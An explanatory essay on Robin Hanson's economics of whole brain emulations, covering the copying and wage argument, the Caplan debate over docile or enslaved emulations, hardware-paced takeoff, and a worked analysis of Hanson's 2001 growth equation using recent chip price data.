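# Whole Brain Emulation Economies and Hardware-Paced AI Takeoff

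## What a brain emulation is and why hardware might set the pace

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to act as that brain would. It would answer questions much as the original person would, and with a suitable robot or virtual body it could do that person's job. Nobody has built one. Older texts also call it an "upload", a "bot" or an "em".

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what would happen to an economy in which firms could put emulations to work, while much of the writing on emulations is about whether they would be conscious or whether a copy of you would still be you. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson thought that with emulations the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month or faster. He also thought that the price and supply of computer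 hardware would largely set the speed, and that no sudden discovery about the nature of intelligence would be needed.

### A scan, cell models and computing power

In computer science, an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of one machine on another. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define the term more strictly in their technical roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by contrast with simulation. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F also matches f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that it reaches the same behaviour by the same internal steps. A program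 that had learned to imitate somebody's emails would at best simulate that person.

Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently, so no model could match the original's behavior exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

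Building an emulation takes a detailed scan of a brain, working models of each type of cell, and enough computing power to run the result. The most likely scanning method starts with a dead brain, which technicians would preserve chemically, cut into very thin slices and photograph under electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap broadly agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes can show which cells connect to which, but they show much less of the chemistry, and researchers don't yet know how much of a cell's function they could work out from its shape.

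A scan records the brain at a single moment. To run an emulation, the builders also need a model of each type of cell that gives its output signals and changes in internal state for any pattern of incoming signals. In *Economics of the Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson expected these models to take longer to develop than the scanners or the computers, though he saw no reason why the remaining cell types should be harder to model than those already done. Nobody knows how detailed the models must be. Most of the workshop's participants thought the necessary level lay somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, while two thought that the first emulations might have to track the states of protein complexes. All of them assumed what physicists call scale separation, meaning that there is some level above single atoms below which the detail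 stops mattering for behaviour. If the brain has no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

The computer then has to apply the rules to every part of the model, moment by moment. In a 1994 worked example, Hanson assumed that emulating a brain at its ordinary speed needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. The true figure depends on the level of detail, and finer models need far more.

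Mass markets drive progress in computing whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. The other two requirements, microscopy and computational neuroscience, depend on research budgets, and a few necessary techniques, such as identifying cell types automatically from images, have hardly any other use. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore consider hardware the easiest part to forecast. They also expect that a rich investor could quickly scale up scanning or computing, but could do much less to speed up the understanding of neurons.

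### Porting a mind without understanding it

Hanson made the basic case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that designing an intelligent program from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people will ever face. Because hardware keeps improving, computers could then match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program them to think as well as a person.

Hanson compares ordinary AI research to rewriting a program and brain emulation to porting one. A company that wants to run an old program on a new kind of machine can have it written afresh, which requires someone to understand what the program does and how. Or it can port the program, translating it piece by piece into a form the new machine can run. The translator has to know the original's language but not why the program works, so a competent engineer could port a chess program without being able to play chess.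 In brain emulation, the "language" is the behaviour of small brain units such as synapses and cells. Someone who had mastered it could move a whole mind onto a computer without knowing how that mind plans, speaks or recognises a face.

The comparison is a good one, but it makes the job sound easier than it is, because learning the language is itself a scientific problem and may be slow. Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Hanson that emulation needs little understanding of the whole brain, but they add that builders would need to understand some of its function to know which data to collect and whether the emulation was working. Neuroscience could delay the first emulation for decades even if computers were already cheap enough to run it. Hanson's claim about hardware is therefore strongest for the period after the first successful emulation.

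An emulation of a contract lawyer has the lawyer's skills from its first day, without needing a childhood or law school. Hanson assumes that in the early period nobody can take an emulation apart, merge it with another or redesign it. Its owner can choose how many copies to run and how fast to run them. He also assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range that might reach ten million times human speed.

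Those assumptions make the supply of emulated labour easy to calculate. Let c be the computing power that one emulation needs at human speed, and C the total computing power available. If N copies run at s times human speed, then N × s = C/c. Hardware sufficient for a thousand brains can run a thousand people at human speed or one person a thousand times faster, and either way it yields a thousand years of thought per year. Increasing that total requires adding hardware or reducing c, so if c is fixed, the supply can grow only by adding hardware.

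Hanson expected the population of emulations to grow only as fast as people could arrange loans, build the machines and find useful jobs for the new emulations.

### Two views of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy or far exceeding humans. Long before emulations entered the discussion, people who expected a takeoff disagreed about what was limiting AI progress. Some held the hardware-limited view, that the limit was a lack of affordable computing power, while others held the insight-limited view, that it was a lack of ideas about how to use that power.

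Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and Sandberg describe the usual hardware-limited argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), crediting versions of it to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. In this argument, computers more powerful than a human brain will become cheap within several decades. Programmers will then probably need at most two more decades to write software that matches human ability, so human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

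Critics mostly attack the middle step, since people can own a fast machine without knowing what to run on it. Sandberg gave them some support in a blog post about the same work, *Why Early Singularities Are Softer* (2010). He wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Perhaps the necessary ideas have to come one after another, in which case ten thousand people could not do in one year what a thousand could do in ten. His evidence looks weaker now, because the abilities of large neural networks have since risen with the computing power used to train them.

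Whether hardware or insight is the limit also affects how sudden a takeoff would be. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, so few copies can run at first, and growth will depend on adding more machines. If insight is the limit, computers will keep improving until the insight comes, and by then there may be a lot of spare hardware on which to run copies, a situation known as a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff should be fairly gradual and a late one sharp.

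Hanson's position draws on both views. He held something close to the insight-limited view about AI that people design. Because he was pessimistic about AI research, he turned to emulation, which seemed to avoid the need for the missing insights, and he expected hardware to matter so much only in that setting.

### Cheaper computers and more computers

"Hardware-paced" can mean that growth follows the falling price of computing power or the rate at which factories can build more hardware. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Hanson relied on both.

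In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which contains Hanson's growth equation, growth comes mostly from the falling price of computers. In his main example, the price halves every two years, so a firm with a fixed annual budget can buy 32 times as much computing power per year after a decade. Once computers do most of the work in an economy, this price decline begins to drive the whole economy instead of affecting one small sector. Hanson assumed that firms could produce new machines instantly, so factory speed doesn't affect growth in the model.

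In the 1994 paper, the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories made new brains and bodies, provided that somebody paid for them. This growth does not need better technology. Even if chip designs and prices never changed again, manufacturers could still make more chips and use some of the income to build more chip factories. The time it takes to build a factory, or a shortage of energy or materials, would slow them.

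Hanson wrote in his IEEE Spectrum article that making workers as quickly as firms needed them could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. Falling computing costs would raise it further, as would a feedback effect, because a faster-growing economy would use more computers and so learn sooner how to improve them. If chip prices stopped falling, much of the growth in the 2001 model would disappear, but the argument about making workers quickly would still hold.

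### From 1994 to *The Age of Em*

*If Uploads Come First* appeared in the magazine *Extropy*. Four years later, in September 1998, Hanson announced a first formal model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, to an online mailing list. The 2001 paper is a later version of it.

Most of the argument over these ideas dates from 2008. The roadmap and the IEEE Spectrum article came out that year, and from June to December Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly get far ahead of everyone else, an event they both called "FOOM". Hanson expected many competitors and growth across the whole economy. Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued against Hanson from his own premises. Shulman agreed that computing hardware would be the scarce resource for further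 progress once emulated engineers cost less than human ones. But he argued that a project that acquired enough of the existing hardware could use those engineers to improve the emulation software explosively, which would lower c in the arithmetic above.

Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. By Hanson's account in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. According to LessWrong's guide to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the exchange became an e-book in 2013, and Hanson added another post in 2014.

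His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations in great detail, including their friendships and swear words, and puts their arrival roughly a century away. Hanson expected AI designed from scratch to take longer, because experienced researchers had typically told him that their own fields had come only 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in twenty years. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander thought this was weak grounds for dismissing large surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, particularly as Hanson seemed not to have asked neuroscientists the equivalent question. Alexander also pointed out that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. For example, they built cars without imitating muscle and the first aeroplane without flapping wings.

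Alexander has so far been closer to right about the order of arrival. Learned AI systems, whose abilities come from training on data and feedback, already do much skilled work. Hanson's economics might still apply to them. The 2001 paper uses the same equations for programmed minds and copied ones, and in his 2012 talk Hanson sorted his conclusions by what they require. Any machine that can replace workers wholesale, and that its owners can copy cheaply, would bring a population explosion, falling wages and rapid growth. The conclusions that these minds would remember being human, fall in love and gossip apply only to emulations.

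The case for hardware setting the pace is harder to apply to trained AI, because it relied on an emulation being a sealed box. A trained AI system doesn't have to stay faithful to an original, and its developers change its design all the time. The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, points to better training methods, data and network designs as ways for AI to improve quickly on existing chips. Whether a model of copied brains describes trained AI therefore depends a good deal on how far such improvements can go before they too need more hardware.

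## How copying makes workers a product of computer factories

When lawyers' pay rises today, new lawyers arrive only after years of schooling. In 1994, Hanson considered what would happen without that delay, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist.

Someone might offer to pay for a copy of a lawyer. She would keep her possessions, spouse and job, and the copy would start with only her memories and skills. Hanson supposes she will agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt, borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its wages.

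So she will agree to another copy if the expected income is above some level. Each copy starts with the same values, so copying continues until the extra lawyers have pushed pay down to that level. Even if most emulations refuse to be copied, a few who accept can supply the whole market, provided they can't collude to keep pay up. The wage for contract law then ends up near the lowest that any capable emulated lawyer will take. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would be out of work, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of one woman.

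The argument extends to trades that no emulation has yet learned. If a trade pays enough above the minimum some emulation would accept to cover training, lenders will finance copies of that emulation to learn it. Hanson expected some obstacles, because employers need time to absorb new staff, people learn most of a job by watching colleagues, and a large family of near-identical minds may do badly at creative work. He thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. But once a trained worker exists, adding another requires manufacturing only a computer, and perhaps a robot body, so factory output determines how fast the workforce can grow.

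Wages would stop falling when almost no capable emulation thought another copy worth making, or when a poorer life would make workers too unproductive to pay even for that life. Hanson expected wages to fall to the second limit, because lenders would look for the few capable people willing to work for the least. Those people would be most likely to repay their loans, and their descendants would soon outnumber everyone else.

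### What a year of emulated labour costs

An emulation needs no food, so its subsistence is mostly the cost of a computer. Hanson gave a formula for that cost in his 2001 growth paper. Suppose an investor buys a computer, rents it out for a year and then sells it. The rent has to match the interest that the money could have earned elsewhere, and it also has to make up for the fall in the computer's resale value. Once it pays to build machines that can replace workers, competition among investors brings the wage to the same level:

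yearly wage = (interest rate + rate of hardware price decline) × hardware price

In his notation this is Y_M = (I − ln′P)P, where Y_M is the extra output from one more unit of computing, I is the interest rate, P is the hardware price, and ln′P is the price's proportional rate of change, which is negative when prices fall.

If hardware costs $100,000 per emulation, interest is 5 per cent, and the hardware's price halves every two years, the price falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 per cent a year. Adding the two rates gives 39.7 per cent, so the wage is about $39,700 a year before energy and upkeep. Interest accounts for $5,000 of that, and the rest covers the machine's loss of value. The wage falls with the price of hardware, to about $19,800 after two years and about $1,240 after ten, which is far too little to feed and house a human competitor in a rich country.

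For a given hardware price, labour costs more this year if the price is falling faster, because investors would rather wait to buy. If the price stayed at $100,000, the formula would give a wage of only $5,000, though this relies on Hanson's simplifying assumption that machines never wear out.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expected emulations to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. That would bring the first year's cost in the example to about $79,000, too much to undercut a human who earns $60,000. If energy costs fell as fast as hardware costs, the emulation would be cheaper than the human within a year.

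In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson added two smaller items to the wage. One is the cost of training divided by the number of copies who share it, and the other is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. With a million copies, even a very expensive education adds next to nothing to each one's wage. Talent would also stop earning a premium, because firms could copy the most gifted lawyer as cheaply as anyone else. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes, Hanson concludes that firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

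He estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have been scanned for competing jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. On the figures above, an emulation paid $300,000 would still be within that range. Wages would fall steeply mainly because computers get cheaper, with competition keeping pay tied to their price.

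### One fast worker or many slow ones

If cost rises in proportion to speed, a faster mind costs no more per subjective year. At the prices above, a worker running at a thousand times human speed needs $100 million of hardware, and the rent is $39.7 million a year. The worker lives through a thousand subjective years each calendar year, so each subjective year still costs $39,700.

The hardware cost of an hour of work depends on how much of its time an emulation spends working. One that works eight hours in every 24 costs about $13.60 per working hour in hardware rent. Hanson told io9 that a copy made in the morning and ended after an eight-hour shift needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work, or about $4.50 in rent. He calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, although anything a spur learns is lost when it ends.

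An emulation's cost should be proportional to its speed because a brain uses billions of slow cells at once. One electronic processor can simulate many cells slowly or a few cells quickly, so doubling the number of processors roughly doubles the speed. In the book's chapter *Scales*, Hanson notes that neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch ten billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than a person. Expensive energy or cooling would lower that top speed. At low speeds, memory limits the savings. The research group AI Impacts explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that halving an emulation's speed halves its computing bill but doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

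Between those limits, owners would choose speeds to suit the job. In a post about fast bosses, Hanson expects an emulation that operates a small, quick machine to be fast. He also expects managers to be fast, because one quick mind can coordinate work that would otherwise take several people and many meetings. Colleagues who often talk to each other would settle on a common speed.

Hanson puts the typical emulation's speed at about 1,000 times human speed. He thinks that minds, like other complex systems, become less flexible as they age, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he gave an emulation a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. He assumes the economy doubles every month, so jobs would change a great deal within a few months. A worker at 1,000 times human speed lives through about 83 years in one month, so most of a career fits into one doubling. Running faster would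 make conversation awkward because signal delays would feel longer. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which already feels like a tenth of a second to such a worker. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the greatest distance at which two of these workers can meet comfortably in virtual reality.

In the chapter *Variations* he allows a factor of four either way, and he expects speeds to drift down as cities grow and signals travel further. The estimate depends on the assumption that the economy doubles every month. If it doubled once a year, a century-long career would fit within one doubling at about 100 times human speed.

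### Volunteers, laws and ageing minds

The copying argument's safest assumption is probably that some people would agree to be copied and work for low wages. Most of today's workers would refuse, but an employer needs only a handful of able volunteers among billions. Hanson told io9 that some emulations would even offer themselves free to anyone who wanted to run them. Collusion is a bigger threat to the argument. In 1994 he expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their wages up. That works only while nobody else can do the job equally well, so he predicts low wages only once many people have been scanned.

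Whether the law would allow copying is much less certain. Hanson expected some governments to ban or restrict it, but he thought emulations would then appear in another country, which would soon outgrow the rest. Minimum-wage laws would have the same weakness, and employers could also evade them by using hidden copies.

The bioethicist James Hughes thought this far too resigned. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he called for strong regulation to slow the change and for a guaranteed basic income. Hanson answered that the only way to hold emulations' wages far above the cost of making them is to prevent most of them from existing, with population controls "far more Draconian" than China's at the time. He is right about wages, but a basic income doesn't depend on wages. Hanson himself had suggested taxing copies to compensate people who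 lost out, and in his 2001 model human incomes can rise quickly while wages collapse, if humans keep their share of the capital.

Enforcement might also be easier than Hanson suggests. A hidden copy still needs a computer, so a government trying to limit the population could track hardware and chip factories instead of minds. The permissive country in his argument would need access to those factories or have to build its own.

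It is also unclear how long copies would stay productive. Hanson conceded in 1994 that after a few hundred subjective years they might go mad in some unknown way or stop learning. He suggested saving a copy of the trained worker before then and restarting from it. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective century takes about five weeks, so firms would be replacing long-serving staff almost continuously and losing those workers' knowledge of customers and tools. This would raise costs without stopping the process. Instability within a few subjective years would be a more serious problem, and nobody has any evidence on whether it would occur.

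### Caplan on docility and slavery

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, accepted the wage argument. On the day the book came out, he wrote that Thomas Malthus's theory of population, which had failed for humans for centuries, "finally comes into its own" when minds can be copied like software. But he objected to Hanson's picture of the workers and to Hanson's very short doubling times.

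Hanson often reasons that because people behave in some way, copies of people will too. But he also says that nearly all emulations will descend from a tiny hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, Hanson's predictions about ordinary human behaviour would mostly fail.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that workers have always varied in this way. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He later added that docility tends to go with neuroticism, and that neurotic people are less productive. But that is a tendency among ordinary people, and an employer who can copy workers needs only one person who is both brilliant and docile. Caplan's point therefore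 holds to some degree, though liking to obey is very different from having no human personality.

Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't motivate emulations with pain. Hanson thought the rarity of pain in modern workplaces showed that pain was little use for complex jobs. He also thought the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody drives with threats. Caplan (2016) answered that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't free to quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. Caplan is right about the gap in the research, but his example is weak because the Soviet scientists had stolen American designs to work from, and one project can't show how much of its speed came from fear.

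In July Caplan (2016) gave a fuller argument that most emulations would effectively be slaves. People would feel little sympathy for them, so the law wouldn't protect them. He argued that slave owners are usually held back by not knowing how much a worker can do, because an impossible quota leads to a lot of pointless punishment. Copying would remove that problem, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and demand as much from all the others.

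This is his most original point, and it holds best for uniform tasks. In a comment on the post, Peter McCluskey noted that if a human owner checks on fast workers once a day, the workers experience about three years between visits. The owner could appoint emulated overseers, but they would probably sympathise with the workers, and someone would have to watch the overseers too.

Hanson had already reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, though no earlier slave owner could copy a worker. He argued that close control by threat suits jobs like rowing a galley or picking cotton, but that for complex work a debt gives the investor nearly as much without ruining motivation. He also put slaves at only about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. That figure is certainly too low for the South, since about a third of the people in the slave states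 were enslaved in 1860. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of the review were wrong and others contestable.

Hanson's better reply, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is about how emulation would begin. Early scanning destroys the brain, so the first subjects must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. He expects them to be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that bans slavery. That protects the first generation, but he admits that attitudes could change later, and that copies of one productive slave could then fill a whole industry.

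He also argues that low wages leave little profit in owning anyone. An owner has to pay for the same computer and electricity as a free worker would, and saves only the part of the wage above that cost. The argument is persuasive if wages are very close to that cost, but much less so if they are three or four times that cost, which his own estimate allows.

Whether emulations would be slaves, as Caplan expects, or borrowers, as Hanson expects, matters a great deal for how they would live but much less for how many there would be. In the 2001 model, whoever builds a machine worker can recover the money through the worker's debts or by owning it, and the hardware rent is the same either way. In both cases, the number of emulations could grow only as fast as factories produced computers to run them.

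## Hanson's growth equation and what drives it

Once factories can make workers, the growth rate depends on how much each extra worker adds to output and how quickly workers get cheaper. In 2001, Hanson calculated a growth rate by changing one part of the Solow-Swan model, the standard model of how labour, capital and technology produce growth.

### What goes into the equation

The model starts from an equation for total output:

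Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Y is the economy's output per year, and A is the general level of technology. If A rises by 1 per cent, the same inputs produce 1 per cent more. L is labour. M is the stock of ordinary computers, which make workers more productive but can't replace them. K is everything else that people can build up, including factories, roads, education and training.

Hanson changes the labour term L. He sets L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. An extra machine worker then raises output by the same amount as an extra human worker.

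Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. (Here c is an exponent, not the computing power that one emulation needs.) If a is 0.25, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. In many textbook versions the exponents add up to one, so doubling every input doubles output, and each exponent equals the share of income that goes to that input. Hanson's exponents are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for K and 0.02 for computers, which add up to only 0.77. Doubling all three inputs therefore raises output by only 71 per cent, as could happen if the supply of land were fixed. He chose a total below one because growth would otherwise keep speeding up and never settle at a steady rate.

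Hanson counts education and training as part of K, so L is only raw labour. This is partly why labour's exponent is just 0.25, even though wages make up more than half of income in most rich countries. The exponents also add up to less than one, so each is only a minimum for that input's share of income.

### From output to growth

When several quantities multiply together, their growth rates add, and an exponent multiplies the growth rate of its own quantity. If g is the growth rate of output, then:

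g = (growth of A) + a × (growth of L) + b × (growth of K) + c × (growth of M)

Hanson takes the growth of A as given. Investors determine the growth of K and M. They add to K until the last unit earns the going interest rate. That last unit adds b × Y/K to output, so if the interest rate is constant, Y/K must be constant too, and K grows at the same rate as output.

Firms add computers until the extra output from one more, c × Y/M, equals its yearly rent. At a constant interest rate, that rent falls at the same rate as the price of hardware, d. The extra output must therefore also fall at rate d, so the number of computers, M, grows at g + d, where g is the growth rate of output. Firms' spending on computers grows as fast as output, and each year the same money buys more of them.

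Labour growth depends on whether machine workers are worth building. While wages are lower than the rent on a machine worker, nobody builds one, and labour grows only with the human population, at rate n. Once the rent falls to the level of wages, investors build enough machine workers to keep the two equal. From then on, wages fall at rate d and labour grows at rate g + d, as computers do.

Putting these growth rates into the equation and solving for g gives one formula for both periods:

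g = (growth of A + a′ × n + c′ × d) / (1 − b − c′)

Before machine labour, a′ = a and c′ = c. Afterwards, a′ = 0 and c′ = a + c. Labour, which had grown only as fast as the human population, then grows like any other use of computers. The formula compares two steady growth rates and doesn't describe the transition between them.

### Growth of 45 per cent a year

Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and hardware prices halve every two years, so d is 34.7 per cent. Before machine labour:

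g = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 2.07 / 0.48 = 4.3 per cent a year

At that rate, which Hanson calls familiar, output doubles every 16 years. After machine labour arrives:

g = (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 10.36 / 0.23 = 45 per cent a year

Output then doubles about every 18 months. These growth rates are continuous, so 45 per cent compounds to 57 per cent over a full year.

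The numerator grows about fivefold, almost entirely because hardware prices now affect inputs with a combined exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The denominator falls by about half because investors can now expand labour, which used to hold growth back, along with everything else. Together these changes make growth ten times faster.

The number of machine workers grows at g + d, or about 80 per cent a year, so it more than doubles every year. Output grows more slowly, so output per worker falls at 34.7 per cent a year, and wages fall with it. But if humans keep a constant share of the capital, their income per person rises by more than 40 per cent a year.

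Hanson knew that such growth would look absurd to many readers. He replied that his 1998 projection of long-run growth trends had a median forecast of the economy doubling every one to two years starting around 2025, though he called the uncertainty large. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes well over a decade to double, so the projection now gives the 45 per cent figure little support.

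### The same economy without cheaper computers

Hanson attributes the faster growth to computers improving faster than technology in general and to machine workers multiplying as fast as employers want them. Setting d to zero separates the two effects, because factories can then still make machine workers but never make them more cheaply.

The formula now gives growth of 1.375 / 0.48, or 2.9 per cent a year, without machine labour and 1 / 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, with it. Making workers in factories therefore adds only about one and a half percentage points to annual growth, and the economy doubles in 16 years instead of 24.

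Without machine labour, halving hardware prices every two years also raises growth only a little, from 2.9 to 4.3 per cent. Growth reaches 45 per cent only when the two are combined, because machine labour lets the price decline affect a large part of the economy. With machine labour, about 41 of those 45 percentage points depend on hardware continuing to get cheaper.

The 2001 model therefore gives weak support to the idea that copying workers is enough for explosive growth. Its exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 per cent. Each round of reinvestment yields less than the one before, and growth soon depends on improvements in technology. An economy could grow quickly at constant prices if it could reproduce all its inputs without this loss, but that is not possible with Hanson's exponents.

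### How fast hardware has been getting cheaper

Hanson's value for d assumes that computing prices halve every two years, and on average they have come close. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose by 49 per cent a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. This is equivalent to a continuous price decline of 39.9 per cent a year, slightly faster than Hanson's. In an older Epoch AI dataset, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processing units (GPUs) in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

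*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. Performance on 16-bit arithmetic, which AI uses heavily, rose by 62.3 per cent a year. Release prices rose by 14.8 per cent a year, so performance per dollar rose more slowly, by 40.8 per cent. Performance per dollar on 32-bit arithmetic rose by 31.3 per cent a year, and memory per dollar rose by only 9 per cent.

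The table puts these rates into Hanson's formula and leaves his other numbers alone.

| Yearly gain per dollar | Growth without machine labour | Growth with machine labour | Doubling time with machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 41% (price halves every two years, Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 49% (AI chips sold 2023–2025, Epoch AI) | 4.5% | 51% | 16 months |
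| 40.8% (16-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 4.3% | 45% | 19 months |
| 31.3% (32-bit arithmetic, Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 4.0% | 36% | 23 months |
| 9% (memory size, Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 3.2% | 14% | 4.8 years |

For arithmetic, Hanson's 2001 assumption has held up very well. But an emulation also needs memory. Hanson estimated in 1994 that it would need 10^15 bits, or 125,000 gigabytes, along with 10^15 instructions per second. NVIDIA's B300, the newest chip that Del Sozzo and colleagues cover, has a peak speed of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If one such operation counts as one instruction, a single chip is fast enough to run four emulations. But it has only 270 gigabytes of memory, so storing one emulation in this kind of memory would take about 460 chips.

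If memory set the cost of an emulation, the last row of the table would apply, and the economy would take nearly five years to double. That is probably too pessimistic. The 9 per cent figure comes from dividing the price of a whole chip by its memory, although buyers pay mostly for the arithmetic, and engineers designing computers for emulations would choose a different balance of the two. Still, Hanson's single hardware price leaves out the question of which part of the computer an emulation would use most.

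The gains in arithmetic may also be hard to repeat. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that NVIDIA raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold by adding circuits for that number format in 2016 and for matrix multiplication in 2017. Designers can make such changes only a limited number of times, and the specialized circuits may not suit a model of brain cells. Many scientific simulations use 64-bit arithmetic, and the performance of NVIDIA's best chips on it has fallen since 2022.

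For an emulation that nobody can redesign, the price of labour falls only as fast as the price of hardware, but for learned AI systems, hardware is only part of that price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. If machine workers got cheaper at that rate and ordinary computers at Epoch AI's rate, Hanson's formula would give a doubling time of about three months. This is not a forecast, since passing a fixed test is much less than doing a job, and a 13-fold annual decline is unlikely to last indefinitely.

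### Human-only jobs and larger exponents

Hanson suggests that some customers may see status in being served by a real person, which would keep a few jobs human however good machines became. If these jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, growth with machine labour is 31 per cent a year instead of 45, and the economy doubles every 27 months.

The effect on wages is much larger. In the main model, human wages fall by half every two years. In this version, wages in the human-only jobs rise with output per person, by about 30 per cent a year, while machine wages keep falling. Whether people grow rich or poor from their work therefore depends on a preference for being served by humans, which barely affects the growth rate.

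Changing the exponents has a bigger effect on growth. Hanson raises all three by 20 per cent and lowers the growth of general technology so that the economy still starts out growing at about 4.3 per cent. The exponents now add up to 0.924, the denominator falls from 0.23 to 0.076, and the doubling time drops below six months. Because the denominator is small, even a small change in it has a large effect on growth. Even with these exponents, growth with machine labour would be only about 4.5 per cent if hardware prices stayed constant.

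There is a good case for using a larger labour exponent for emulations. Hanson includes education in K, so each new machine worker needs training at the usual cost, but a copy of a lawyer already has the lawyer's training. Suppose that half of K's exponent belongs to skills that come free with each copy. Labour's exponent is then 0.5 and K's is 0.25, and the formula gives growth of 83 per cent a year, or a doubling time of ten months. The half is a guess, but some increase in labour's exponent seems right.

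### Learning by doing

In all these calculations, technology improves at a rate that the economy can't affect. Hanson (1998) explained on a mailing list that economists disagree more about models in which growth speeds up technology. Such models also make it easier to get large changes in growth, and he didn't want anyone to accuse him of having "cooked" the result.

The 2001 paper does try one model of this kind, in which people learn by doing. General technology rises with the total output that the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ. Hardware prices fall as total past computer use rises, with a power ψ. In steady growth, A then grows at φ times the growth of output, and hardware prices fall at ψ times the growth of M. (The paper prints Y in place of M in the second relation, but its final formula follows only with M.) The result is:

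g = a′ × n / (1 − b − φ − c′/(1 − ψ))

Hanson picks φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, which reproduce the 16-year doubling time. He then lets machines take over a very small part of human labour, which lowers a′ from 0.25 to 0.241, and the doubling time drops to 13 months. In the main model, the same change only shortens it to 14 years. If a′ falls to 0.24, the denominator is no longer positive and steady growth becomes impossible. Faster growth makes computers cheaper, which speeds up growth further, and nothing in the model limits this feedback.

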